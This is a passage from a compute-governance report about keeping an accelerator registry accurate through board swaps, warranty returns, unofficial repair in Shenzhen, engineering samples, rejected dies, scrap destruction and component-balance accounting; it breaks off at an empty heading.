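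| What the inspector examines | Board number only | Processor identifier only | Both, bound together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old card, without its processor | The label matches, so the card passes unless the inspector switches it on | No processor responds, so the card fails | The card fails, and the entry identifies the missing processor |
| The processor on a new board in a server | An unknown card with no history | A match with the original owner's entry | The same match, plus evidence of a new board |
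| A processor that a repairer has honestly moved to a new board | One missing unit and one unknown unit | No change | A mismatch until the repairer reports the new board |

The processor's identifier is the main evidence, but recording the board number as well lets an inspector walk through a data centre reading labels, then switch on a random sample to confirm that the right processors are behind them. Someone has to update the record after every board replacement, and an owner with many late updates would be hard to tell from one with something to hide. If the board's number is only a printed label and an entry in an ordinary memory chip, a workshop can copy both onto a new board. In that case, a matching pair is still good evidence about the processor but weak evidence that the board is the original.

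A manufacturer could build processors that will not start on an unfamiliar board. The Zhengzhou shop told Gamers Nexus that Nvidia sometimes uses firmware to block particular modifications, though the shop's own 48-gigabyte card started without trouble. A strict lock would make a working processor useless whenever its board failed, unless Nvidia approved the replacement. If the lock relied on a security chip on the old board, a workshop could move that chip along with the processor, as one reader pointed out in a comment on the Tom's Hardware article about the empty card.

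### Whether to register boards

Boards for add-in cards are not worth registering separately. Many factories can make them, a bare board has little value, and people who rebuild cards would order from a supplier that doesn't report. The boards' serial numbers belong in the registry only as part of the processor's entry. The same applies to modules, although a large order for empty H100 modules would be suspicious because almost nobody except Nvidia's manufacturers can use them.

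There is a stronger case for registering baseboards with switch chips. There is about one for every eight accelerators, so the list would be short, and anyone holding smuggled modules needs these baseboards to train large models efficiently. The registry could give each baseboard its own entry and list the modules on it. Nvidia could also report spare baseboards and loose switch chips, and an inspector could ask why a buyer with 100 registered servers had ordered 150 baseboards. These measures would not detect a four-module board without switches or a server full of rebuilt graphics cards.

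## Repairs and warranty returns

Honest operators also remove broken accelerators from their servers. The manufacturer sends a replacement, and the broken unit goes to a repair centre that may take it apart. If nobody updates the registry, it will soon list dismantled units and omit their replacements.

### The authorised path

Most repairs start with an alarm from monitoring software. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Google. The software takes a faulty machine out of service, tests run for many hours, and a diagnostic system picks out the component most likely to be at fault. This is hard because each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. Technicians often begin by unplugging the suspect part and plugging it back in. If the machine fails its tests again, they replace the part, and the cycle continues until the machine passes.

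To return an accelerator, the operator opens a support case. Nvidia authorises the return only after one of its engineers confirms that the unit needs it. According to its 2023 guide, *RMA Process*, Nvidia asks for diagnostic logs and, if the tests find nothing wrong, evidence that the fault follows the board into another machine. The logs include output from Nvidia's management software, so a registry could get the board's serial number and the processor's identifier from a file that operators already send.

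The repair centre then makes its own diagnosis and repairs, replaces or destroys the unit. Each step should leave a record.

| Step | Who acts | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Operator | Date, fault, board serial number and processor identifier, if possible while the unit still responds |
| Removal | Technician | The server the unit came from and the unit that took its place |
| Shipment | Operator and carrier | Return number, dispatch date and arrival date |
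| Diagnosis | Repair centre | Identity on arrival, and whether the processor, memory or board failed |
| Repair | Repair centre | Every part removed or fitted, and any new board serial number |
| Replacement | Manufacturer | The new unit's identity, linked to the old unit's entry |
| Destruction | Whoever destroys the unit | Identity, date, method and witness |

Even a careful operator will get some of this wrong. Wen and colleagues mention that Google's repair histories contain actions that technicians recorded incorrectly.

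### Two errors to expect

The first error occurs when a replacement arrives and the old unit stays in use. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which cover its own line of servers, allow the company to ship a replacement before the customer returns the old part. The customer then has ten days from delivery to hand it to a carrier. If the customer misses that deadline, Nvidia treats the replacement as a sale and invoices the customer at list price. Nvidia can also extend the deadline in writing or waive the return.

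This makes business sense because the customer quickly gets a working machine and Nvidia gets either the old part or the money. But the owner may have two accelerators while the registry lists only one. If the new serial number replaced the old one in the registry, the old unit no longer has an entry.

The second error occurs when an owner writes a unit off and somebody later gets it working. This can happen because a unit that fails in a data centre often still works in whole or in part. Wen and colleagues report that more than 95% of the components their system labels faulty are faulty, so nearly one in twenty could still work. If the fault is on the board, a workshop can move the working processor to another board.

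Other units work, but not reliably enough for their owners. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 Nvidia processors in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. These processors have spare rows of memory and switch to them when ordinary rows fail. Delta's engineers replace a processor that repeatedly has no spare available for a failed row. A buyer who can't get a new processor may still want one in that condition.

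A registry should therefore mark a unit as written off and never delete its entry. For the H100 and later data-centre processors, it should also keep the public key. If a processor with a written-off key answers a challenge, somebody has revived it. This check works only if somebody sends a challenge, and the new owner is unlikely to request one.

### How many accelerators fail

Nvidia publishes no return rate. In the quarter ending in April 2026, it expected to pay $2.95 billion in warranty claims over the following year, according to opencapital.sh, a site that compiles company filings. That figure can't be converted into a number of accelerators because it covers many products and one serious defect could account for much of it.

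Operators' own reports are more useful. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the usual starting point, lists the unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Meta's training on up to 16,384 H100s. Faulty processors caused 148 and faulty HBM caused 72. These 220 faults equal 1.3% of the accelerators in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 accelerators. HBM caused 155 of the interruptions and faulty processors 50, together about 30% of the total. If each server held eight accelerators, the combined rate for these two faults was about 3% per accelerator per year. Some faults listed under connections inside the server also involved accelerators, and counting all of those would raise the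 rate to about 5%. Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in processor failures to earlier work on particular faults and the quick removal of malfunctioning units.

Many interruptions end without anyone touching the hardware, so neither figure is a replacement rate. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance, where restarting training on the same hardware resolved 23% of failures, and a study of 256 accelerators, where it resolved 73%. If the same shares applied to Meta's 9%, between 2% and 7% of accelerators a year would need more than a restart, and a reset would be enough for some of those.

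Replacements can be rarer still. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Of 58 incidents, eight required new hardware, and only one of those involved replacing an accelerator. The buyers had selected the units for quality, so the result is weak evidence about the average second-hand V100.

Some published rates are much higher because they include more kinds of failure. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures of all kinds in 55 days on 504 accelerators. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many failures needed repair by the vendor. IBM's rate probably covers every part of a server.

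| Source | What it counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Processor and HBM faults that interrupted training | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | The same two kinds of fault in a later job | 3% |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | All failures, including software | 22% |
| *ReviveMoE*, citing IBM | Hardware failures, probably of any server part | 24% to 60% |
| *DumpsterCluster* | Accelerators replaced | 0.8% |

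For planning, 9% is a cautious rate, and 3% is probably closer to the actual rate for a well-run fleet. The rate could rise again as accelerators carry more memory. *Leto* cites a study in which uncorrectable memory errors occurred 3.2 times as often on H100s as on older A100s, which had less than half as much HBM.

Suppose a registry lists 5 million accelerators and 9% of them are repaired or returned each year. The registry would have to follow 450,000 cases a year. If it lost track of 2% of them, it would lose 9,000 units, almost as many as the 10,000 chips in the smaller of Baker's hypothetical treaty violations. At a 3% rate, it would follow 150,000 cases and lose 3,000 units. Because losses accumulate, the registry could lose track of no more than about 0.4% of cases at the 9% rate if it were to lose fewer than 10,000 units over five years.

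Ordinary mistakes would scatter those 9,000 units among thousands of owners, and many of the units would be beyond repair. The greater danger is that, with thousands of returns going astray each year, an owner could divert 500 units on purpose without standing out.

An inspector could look for owners who report too many failures, but published failure rates vary too much to help much. An owner of 10,000 accelerators could report anywhere from 80 to 900 failures a year and cite a study in support. The registry would need its own averages for each model and age. Large operators already have the data. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) mentions that Meta tracks a hardware-swap rate for both its Nvidia and AMD accelerators, but doesn't give the rate.

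### The repair trade in Shenzhen

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted accelerators in China, so other companies do it. Two unnamed firms in Shenzhen said that about a dozen companies offered such repairs, according to a July 2025 Reuters article carried by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. Both firms mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and other models.

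One repair firm had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it took up AI accelerators in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 accelerators a month, at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. A second firm had switched from renting out accelerators to repairing them. It could handle up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of the original price. The services included diagnosing faults in boards and memory, repairing fans and replacing broken parts.

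Repair is an easy choice because it costs far less than replacement. Thubron reports in *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* that an H100 sells for $45,000 to $53,000 on the black market in China, so the first firm's repair fee was about 3% to 6% of the price of another H100.

The report is good evidence that a substantial number of H100s had reached China in breach of US controls. The United States banned the H100 from sale there before Nvidia launched it, so a steady business in repairing them is hard to explain otherwise. Nvidia sold the A100 for more than two years before the ban, however, so an A100 being repaired in Shenzhen may be entirely lawful. The repair itself is legal under Chinese law.

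The repair figures are much weaker evidence of how many accelerators were smuggled. At full capacity, the two firms could repair 8,400 units a year. If 9% of accelerators need repair each year, that capacity would serve a fleet of about 93,000. But industry sources told Reuters that an accelerator generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies a yearly repair rate of 20% to 50% and a fleet of 17,000 to 42,000. Including the other ten or so firms might double these totals or add little. Some of the units were A100s, and repair firms have a commercial reason to say they are busy.

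Reuters did not show that anyone diverted parts or establish where the repair firms obtained their replacements. An Nvidia spokesperson called the use of restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." The economic claim is hard to reconcile with firms that say they fix hundreds of units a month.

### Longer lives and donor parts

Unofficial repair increases the number of working unregistered accelerators without new shipments. If 10,000 smuggled H100s were in use, 9% of those still working failed each year, and nobody repaired them, about 6,200 would work after five years. If workshops could fix 70% of the failures, about 8,700 would. An analyst who assumed that smuggled hardware wears out quickly because Nvidia won't service it would miss about 2,500 accelerators.

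The workshops can buy replacement fans and many power components on the open market, but a working H100 package has to come from another H100. Two units with different faults, such as a damaged board and a dead processor, can make one that works, so every broken accelerator has some value as a donor. The most convenient donors are units that a registered owner has written off, because nobody is looking for them.

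In Salpekar and colleagues' list, HBM faults outnumbered processor faults by three to one. These failures make donors even more useful, because a package with one failed stack usually still contains a sound logic die and several good stacks. Separating them is difficult, but smugglers reportedly already do something similar with decoy processors. If they can recover enough stacks to make a profit, failed accelerators would be another source of memory.

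Some unofficial repair is innocent. Reuters's sources put the normal warranty at three years, and under the DGX terms Nvidia's support ends when the product changes owners. The owners of the second-hand V100s had no vendor support and would have had to do their own repairs or replace more units. A registry should let independent repairers file the same records as Nvidia's centres, or it will drive lawful owners out of its records.

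### A return procedure

US export law already contains part of a workable procedure. *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), sets out when a company may send replacement parts abroad without a new licence. Each new part must replace one old part. The old part must be destroyed abroad or returned promptly, though the rule doesn't specify a number of days. Companies may use the exception to top up an authorised stock of spares abroad as technicians use them, but not to build up extra stock.

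The rule also requires exporters to keep a record of each repair, including its location and a certificate that the old item was returned or destroyed. This requirement covers certain military goods and explosives detectors but not accelerators, and it requires quantities but not serial numbers. The rule does require serial numbers for firearms that enter the United States for repair, so there is a precedent for tracking individual items.

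An old accelerator should reach the repair centre before its replacement ships or soon afterwards, and should stay registered to its owner until it arrives. If it has not arrived by the tenth day after the replacement's delivery, when Nvidia would normally send an invoice, the registry should count both units as the owner's and open both to inspection. This does not imply wrongdoing, because the owner may have kept the old unit for a good reason.

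If the unit is still missing after, say, 30 days, the owner should have to show it to an inspector or prove that it was destroyed. Manufacturers could also stop sending that owner replacements in advance. This would be a fairly small change, since Nvidia's terms already release the company from its service obligations when a customer fails to return parts.

On arrival, the repair centre should read the unit's identity electronically and compare it with the failure report. A label is not enough, because people have been sold empty RTX 4090 cards. If the processor won't respond, the centre can look for the package marking and try to read the die's fused identifier with factory tools. A badly damaged die may be unreadable, in which case the best available evidence is the package itself, which the centre can check is the right kind and keep.

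The centre should then log each part it removes and where it went. Nvidia may use refurbished parts or whole refurbished units in repairs, so a processor that one customer returned in March could lawfully turn up at another customer's site in June. Without a record of the repair, the registry would raise a false alarm, and inspectors would begin to ignore alarms if this happened often.

### What it costs honest operators

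The extra paperwork would be modest. If it took 15 minutes per case, 450,000 cases would take 112,500 hours a year, or the work of about 60 full-time employees worldwide.

Waiting for replacements would be a bigger burden. One failed accelerator can put an eight-accelerator server out of action. If 9% of accelerators failed each year and each failure idled a whole server for an extra week, about another 1.4% of the fleet would be idle at any time. That is a good reason to let replacements ship first. Operators can also keep spares on site, and Nvidia sells them for its DGX servers, according to its *Value Add Support Services*. At the 9% rate, an owner of 10,000 accelerators would use about 17 spares a week. But a spare is a complete working accelerator, so it needs its own registry entry from the day it arrives.

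The hardest cases are data centres that never let failed hardware leave. Nvidia's *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes a paid service that lets owners of its A100 and H100 servers keep defective components that may hold sensitive data. The broadest version covers every component. Nvidia sends a replacement and may never get the old unit back. An operator with 100,000 accelerators could write off as many as 9,000 a year this way, with only its own word as evidence.

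Some of these operators could destroy their storage drives but return their processor packages, which are a much smaller risk because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Intelligence agencies and some banks may refuse to return even the packages. A registry should then accept destruction on site if someone reads the package's identity first and a camera or inspector records the destruction.

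The inspector could visit once a month instead of coming for each failed unit. At a failure rate of 3% a year, a site with 100,000 accelerators would produce about 250 failed units a month, which staff could lock in a sealed cage until the visit. A secret site could use an inspector from its own government who has the right clearance, but other countries in an international registry would then have to trust that inspector's reports.

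## Engineering samples, rejected parts and scrap

A returned accelerator can be checked against its registry entry, but chip companies also hold hardware that never had an entry because it was never sold as a finished product. Engineering samples are working units that a designer lends to partners before launch. Rejected parts have failed a specification, though some can still compute. Scrap includes packages that failed after assembly and, eventually, old accelerators from data centres.

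| Hardware | Where it arises | Who holds it | Share of output | What normally happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering samples | Trial production | The designer, server makers, software companies | Unpublished, probably below 1% | Return to the designer |
| Rejected logic dies | Wafer test | Foundry or test contractor | Unpublished | Destruction |
| Rejected HBM stacks | The memory maker's tests | Memory maker | Perhaps 30% at SK Hynix | Destruction |
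| Failed packages | Final test | TSMC or an OSAT | Unpublished | Destruction and metal recovery |
| Retired accelerators | Data centres | Owners, resellers, recyclers | Eventually all of it | Resale, use for parts or recycling |

### Engineering samples

Server makers have to design their machines before a new processor goes on sale, so chip designers lend them early units. Intel describes its engineering samples as pre-production processors that remain its property and may not be sold by borrowers. They often have more features than the production version. Intel lends samples of its Xeon server processors on similar terms, and under its desktop processor warranty terms, it can keep any sample sent in for service. Nvidia doesn't publish its terms for accelerator samples, but they are probably similar.

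Other companies can have samples for months before launch. Nvidia shipped the first samples of Vera Rubin, its new data-centre platform, in February 2026 and planned to start production shipments in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. Nvidia has since announced full production. If Nvidia kept to its plan, a registry that recorded accelerators at sale would have had no entry for these working units for at least four months.

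No designer publishes how many samples it makes. Foundries usually process wafers in lots of 25, which hold about 1,500 H100-sized dies. A designer that ran ten lots before launch would have about 15,000 dies, less than 1% of the output of a product that sells two million units. Not all of those dies would work, and many would never leave the designer, but the total still exceeds the 10,000 chips in the smaller of Baker's hypothetical treaty violations.

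Some engineering samples reach the resale market. Partridge, in *Identifying Intel Engineering Samples*, counted 97 online listings for Intel samples and 11 for AMD samples in 2021. In July 2025 a buyer paid $1,999 on eBay for a sample of an Nvidia gaming card with 20 gigabytes of memory instead of the usual 12, according to Mein-MMO's *Deal on eBay surprises users*.

The best-known case that may involve AI accelerators is harder to interpret. Sellers in China offered A100s with 124 of the die's 128 compute blocks switched on, compared with 108 in the standard product. One version had 96 gigabytes of memory because it used six HBM stacks instead of the standard five. Tom's Hardware's *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market* reported this version on eBay for $18,000 to $19,800. Its board had three power connectors instead of one, which suggests an engineering board.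 Wccftech's *NVIDIA A100 “Ampere” GPUs With 7936 Cores Being Sold In China* called the cards prototypes.

But nobody has established whether the cards came from Nvidia's laboratory or were made by Nvidia for a particular client. Nvidia did sell unusual A100s. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, points to a 96-gigabyte version in Switzerland's Alps machine and a 64-gigabyte version in Italy's Leonardo. Leonardo's published specifications also list 124 compute blocks. An odd specification is therefore weak evidence that a unit is a sample, and an inspector would need Nvidia's record of the die to know whether it is one.

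Borrowed samples sit in workrooms that the designer doesn't control. A former employee of the Taiwanese server maker Quanta stole parts from its site nine times between February and June 2023, according to the Taiwan Taoyuan District Court's *刑事判決 113年度訴字第212號*. He took 83 processors and 833 memory modules and storage drives, some of them from a locked room for test equipment. The room's manager testified that staff noticed missing items on 5 June, more than three months after the first theft. These were ordinary server parts, and none is identified as a sample in the judgment. Quanta also builds AI servers, and a sample accelerator in a room like that would be worth far more than the parts he took.

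### Rejected dies and memory

Whether a die is a reject depends partly on what its designer is willing to sell. Large dies are often imperfect. In a common model, the share of dies with no defect at all is

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the die's area in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre. The H100's die covers 8.14 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a typical assumption for a mature process, *Y* is about 44%. Of the 60 or so dies on a wafer, about 27 would be flawless and 33 would have at least one defect.

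Nvidia can sell many of those 33, since the server version of the H100 needs only 132 working compute blocks and the card version 114. The H20, a slower product that Nvidia designed for China, reportedly uses 78. Nvidia could therefore use a die with 100 working blocks in an H20, but might reject it if it sold only H100s. Even as a reject, that die would have about three-quarters as many working blocks as a server H100.

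Rejected dies stay with the foundry or the test contractor, whose staff are best placed to use them. Wang and Hsiao report in *King Yuan Electronics recovers most stolen semiconductor test equipment, strengthens controls* that an engineer at a large Taiwanese testing company allegedly stole and resold more than 50 test boards and other equipment. The company recovered over 80% of the stolen items. Nobody has linked the theft to rejected accelerators, but anyone sorting untested dies would need such equipment.

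Memory makers probably have more rejects than packagers do. If the 70% yield that Reuters reported for SK Hynix applies to finished stacks, the company rejects about 340,000 stacks for every 800,000 it can sell. One cause is warping, which gets worse as makers stack more and thinner layers, according to The Asia Business Daily. Some rejected stacks may still work at a lower speed or with less capacity, but there is no public figure for how many.

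### Good memory in failed packages

Failed packages are more attractive than rejected stacks, because memory makers test their stacks before selling them to be packaged. Suppose a packager assembles 100,000 packages with eight stacks each, and 5% fail. Packagers don't publish their real losses, so the 5% is only an illustration. The 5,000 failed packages then contain 40,000 stacks. The number that somebody could reuse is

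*R* = *P* × *L* × *s* × *g* × *r*

where *P* is the number of packages, *L* the share that fail, *s* the stacks in each, *g* the share of those stacks that are still sound, and *r* the share that survive removal.

If each failed package has one bad stack, 35,000 stacks are sound. If one in four of these survives removal, 8,750 remain. They would be worth $35 million at the $4,000 per stack that a Shenzhen broker quoted for HBM3E, and would be enough for about 1,000 working accelerators after another 5% assembly loss. If three in four survived, there would be enough for about 3,100 accelerators.

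At the lower survival rate, the scrap from about a million packages would hold enough memory for 10,000 accelerators. The holder would still need logic dies, but Chinese accelerator makers can get those more easily than memory.

The packager holds the failed packages but may not own them. If the designer bought the memory and supplied it for assembly, its contract with the packager decides who can dispose of the scrap. A registry should therefore name both the holder and the owner.

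### Retired accelerators

Retired accelerators differ from the other scrap because they should already have registry entries, and many still work. In May 2026 Edgevana's *Live Inventory* (2026) offered 7,840 used H100s in 980 servers, but the listings don't show how many were sold. Private sales are harder to track. Tom's Hardware's *Dev gambles on 'obviously fake' $8K Grace Hopper system* describes a developer who found a used Nvidia server on Reddit and paid about $8,000 for it, a tenth of its estimated value.

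Old hardware can gain value where new hardware is scarce. In China, the price of a server with A100s, a five-year-old model, roughly tripled in 2026 to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000), according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, also from Tom's Hardware, cites a DIGITIMES report that firms were stripping used A100s and H100s and rebuilding them into systems for running AI models. Entries for retired units should therefore stay open, like those for written-off units.

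### How discarded chips return to trade

Researchers began studying the return of discarded chips long before governments controlled accelerators. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) sorts counterfeit parts into seven categories. The last column of the table applies each category to accelerators.

| Category | Meaning | What it could be in an accelerator registry |
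|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used part that somebody sells as new | A retired package on a new board |
| Remarked | A part with false markings | An older processor labelled as a newer one |
| Overproduced | Extra parts that a contractor makes outside its contract | Dies that no customer ordered |
| Out-of-specification or defective | A part that failed its tests | A rejected die or stack |
| Cloned | An unauthorised copy of a design | A copied die, which would need an advanced foundry |
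| Forged documentation | False certificates or history | A false record of destruction |
| Tampered | An altered die, package or firmware | A processor that reports a false identity |

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Winning the Battle Against Counterfeit Semiconductor Products* (2013) explains that most counterfeits come from electronic waste, where workers remove chips from old boards and print new markings on them. Recycled and remarked parts accounted for more than 80% of counterfeit incidents at the time. Some counterfeiters move a die from its old package to a new one, which is especially hard to detect because the new package shows no sign of alteration.

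These counterfeit figures describe ordinary chips, many of them cheap or obsolete, so they can't show how often people reuse accelerators. Buyers report counterfeits because somebody deceived them, so the figures could also entirely miss sales to companies that knowingly buy rejected accelerators and have no reason to complain.

According to the association, chipmakers physically destroy all components that fail final test, often by burning them to recover the metals. This is the industry's description of its own practice, and it probably has exceptions. Guin and colleagues write that insiders may knowingly sell defective parts, or that thieves may steal them. CALCE, a reliability research centre at the University of Maryland, lists packaging and test companies, recyclers and scrap among the possible sources of counterfeits (2017). *Fake Chips Proliferating in China Market, Spreading Overseas*,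 a Tom's Hardware article, repeats a second-hand claim that distributors mix faulty and recycled chips with good ones and sell them as one batch.

Industry standards differ in how strictly they control scrap. Circuits Assembly's *JEDEC's New JESD243* compares AS5553A, which is for companies that use electronic parts, with JESD243, which is for manufacturers. AS5553A requires specific methods to keep excess and failed parts out of the supply chain. JESD243 calls for only a policy and a methodology, although manufacturers have most of the rejects. JEDEC, which publishes JESD243, has since revised it. A separate international standard, which IEC (2024) amended, has a clause on controlling scrap.

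### Missing evidence of large-scale diversion

No public case shows anyone diverting accelerator samples, rejects or factory scrap on a large scale. The nearest cases involve other goods. In 2023, a man stole 1,561 kilograms of scrap solder balls from the scrap area of ASE, the packaging contractor, according to Taiwan Ciaotou District Court's *刑事簡易判決 113年度簡字第1301號*. If someone could take that much metal, taking a few trays of failed packages would not be difficult, but packagers may guard chips and solder differently.

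The accelerator cases that reach court tend to involve complete machines. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports charges against nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro. A smuggler who can get whole servers has little reason to salvage scrap. But servers have serial numbers and shipping papers that help investigators trace them, while hardly anyone outside the factories counts failed packages. The absence of cases involving scrap is weak evidence that the trade is small, because so few people have looked for it.

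### Recording samples and rejects

The designer should register each sample when it first powers on, before lending it to anyone. An early sample may not have its final cryptographic key, so the entry should use the die's fused identifier or wafer position along with the package marking. It should also name the borrower and give the date the loan ends. Borrowers could count their samples every month, which would probably have exposed the thefts at Quanta much sooner.

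For rejected dies, the foundry can submit the wafer map it already has. One file covers about 60 H100 dies, so this would take little work. The map should include the number of working compute blocks, because a die with 100 good blocks deserves more attention than one with a short circuit. For failed packages, the packager should list the identity of every logic die and memory stack from its assembly records.

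Designers could also make stolen rejects less useful. Guin and colleagues describe secure split test, a method that builds security measures into the chip and gives its designer control over part of the factory's testing. If a die stayed locked until the designer approved its test results, a rejected or overproduced one would be much harder to use, though the lock would not protect the HBM beside the die.

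*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Thottungal Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024) proposes linked ledgers, run by different groups of companies, that would let a buyer trace the full history of a package and each die in it. The ledgers could also record which parts went into failed packages, but a dishonest packager could still enter a false account of what happened to those parts.

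Other methods test the hardware directly. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) divides the authentication of a package's dies among several of those dies, so that no single company has to see the raw signatures. *ChipletQuake* (2025) uses a sensor on one trusted die to check the neighbouring dies and the interposer by measuring the shared power network. The researchers tested it on a multi-die programmable chip. Both methods might one day help an inspector recognise salvaged parts in a working accelerator, but they need power, so they cannot check a dead package in a scrap bin.

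### How much damage counts as destroyed

A certificate of destruction is of little use unless everyone agrees on what counts as destroyed. The standards for counterfeit parts don't appear to set a threshold for destruction that a registry could adopt. The definition has to cover every valuable part of the package, because the memory can survive damage that destroys the processor.

| Damage | What somebody could still use | Destroyed? |
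|---|---|---|
| Board cut up | The whole package | No |
| Processor disabled electronically | The memory stacks | No |
| Hole drilled through the logic die | The memory stacks | No |
| Every logic die and stack broken into small fragments | Metals | Yes |
| Whole package incinerated | Metals | Yes, if a witness counted the packages going in |

DIN 66399, a German standard for destroying data media, sets maximum fragment sizes that a registry could adopt. Its third level for electronic media allows fragments of up to 160 square millimetres. An HBM2E stack covers about 110 square millimetres, so an intact stack could meet that limit. The fourth level's limit of 30 square millimetres would require breaking each stack into at least four pieces.

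Packagers should crush failed packages before sending them to a recycler. The recycler could still recover the metals, and nobody would have to guard intact memory in transit. A record of the crushing should list each package's identity, the date, the method and the witness. If no inspector can attend, the packager could film the whole process, from reading the identities to producing the final fragments.

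Inspectors should also check that the packages still contain their memory before anyone crushes them. They could X-ray a random sample, using the same arithmetic as Baker's. If somebody had removed the memory from 1% of the 5,000 failed packages in the example (50 packages, or 400 stacks), X-raying 230 packages would give inspectors about a 90% chance of noticing.

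## Reconciling parts with registered units

Records of returned accelerators, rejected dies and crushed packages are of little use separately. An inspector has to add up the quantities in them and compare the total with what suppliers delivered. If a packager received 100,000 memory stacks and can account for only 99,000, somebody has to explain the other 1,000.

### The component balance

A component balance makes this comparison for one kind of part, at one site, over one period:

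*missing parts* = opening stock + receipts − parts in registered units − verified scrap − other declared shipments − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors do nearly the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, and call the result "material unaccounted for". The number of missing parts reflects counting errors, late paperwork and parts that staff broke and threw away without a record, as well as any theft.

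Suppose a packager starts a quarter with 70,000 HBM stacks and receives another 100,000. It finishes 11,500 registered accelerators with eight stacks each, which accounts for 92,000. Another 600 packages fail, and an inspector counts the 4,800 stacks in them before anyone crushes them. The packager returns 500 faulty stacks to the memory maker and has 72,000 left at the end of the quarter. The balance is

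170,000 − 92,000 − 4,800 − 500 − 72,000 = 700

Those 700 stacks would be enough for 87 accelerators. A negative result would also need explaining, because it would mean the packager had used stacks that no supplier reported sending.

| Term | Who supplies it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Packager | The closing count from the previous period |
| Receipts | Packager | The memory maker's or foundry's delivery records, and customs filings |
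| Parts in registered units | Registry, using the number of parts in each model | X-rays of a random sample, and identifiers read at final test |
| Verified scrap | Packager and whoever destroys it | A witnessed count before destruction |
| Other declared shipments | Packager | The recipient's own receipts |
| Closing stock | Packager | A physical count, with serial numbers from a random sample |

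A check is independent only if the second figure comes from someone with separate records and, preferably, different interests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare registry entries with factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and purchase data from large computing companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that firms document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. They also suggest chip factory inspections that include inventory audits, and think these inspections could begin within a year.

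Closing stock is the hardest term to check because most of it is on the production line. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a package takes about eight weeks to go through packaging, final assembly and testing. The packager in the example would then have about 61,500 of its 72,000 stacks inside unfinished packages. A 1% error in counting closing stock would be 720 stacks, more than the whole discrepancy. The inspector could stop the line to count everything, which would be very expensive, or use the factory's tracking software and check a sample by hand.

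Finished units can also wait a long time for a buyer. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Each H200 has six memory stacks, so a registry that recorded accelerators only at sale would have left about 4.2 million stacks unaccounted for.

### License Exception HBM

US export law already requires a simple parts count for some memory. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets a company send certain controlled HBM stacks to a packaging plant without applying for a licence. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or a Country Group A:5 country, and have no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It must ship the stacks directly to the plant and can't sell them through a distributor. If the stacks are going to Macau or a D:5 country, the company that designed the finished chip must have bought them directly.

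Nobody has to count the stacks if the packager has its headquarters in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, which include South Korea and Taiwan, and has no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The packager only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. The plant can be in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that American or allied ownership removes its national security concerns about the location. Like the attestations under the foundry rule, the confirmation relies on the packager's honesty.

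Any other packager must return the finished packages to the exporter. The exporter compares the number of memory stacks inside them with the number it sent, and only then forwards the packages to the designer. A discrepancy of more than 1% is a red flag, the regulations' term for a warning sign that a company must resolve before going ahead. Until the exporter resolves it, the exporter may not release the packages or send more memory to that designer or packager.

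If the exporter can't resolve the discrepancy, it must report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) within 60 days of finding it. The report gives the shipment date, the quantities sent and returned, the designer or consignee, the packaging site, the end use, and the steps the exporter has taken or plans to take. BIS expected to receive about ten of these reports a year.

This is a useful precedent because it gives a named company a number to check, a tolerance and a deadline, and because stopping further shipments gives the packager a strong reason to cooperate. But the count has never applied to the accelerators that a registry would cover, because the rule excludes stacks as dense as those in Huawei's 910C and the finished packages must generally fall below the 3A090 limits.

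The rule also uses only two terms of the component balance, receipts and parts in finished packages, and does not count scrap or stock separately. The exporter does the counting, although it would lose business by reporting a discrepancy. Exporters must enter the code C71 when they file these shipments in the US export system, according to BIS (2024). An inspector could use the filings to check the quantities sent, but the system records goods that leave the United States, and Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM in South Korea.

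### What 1% allows

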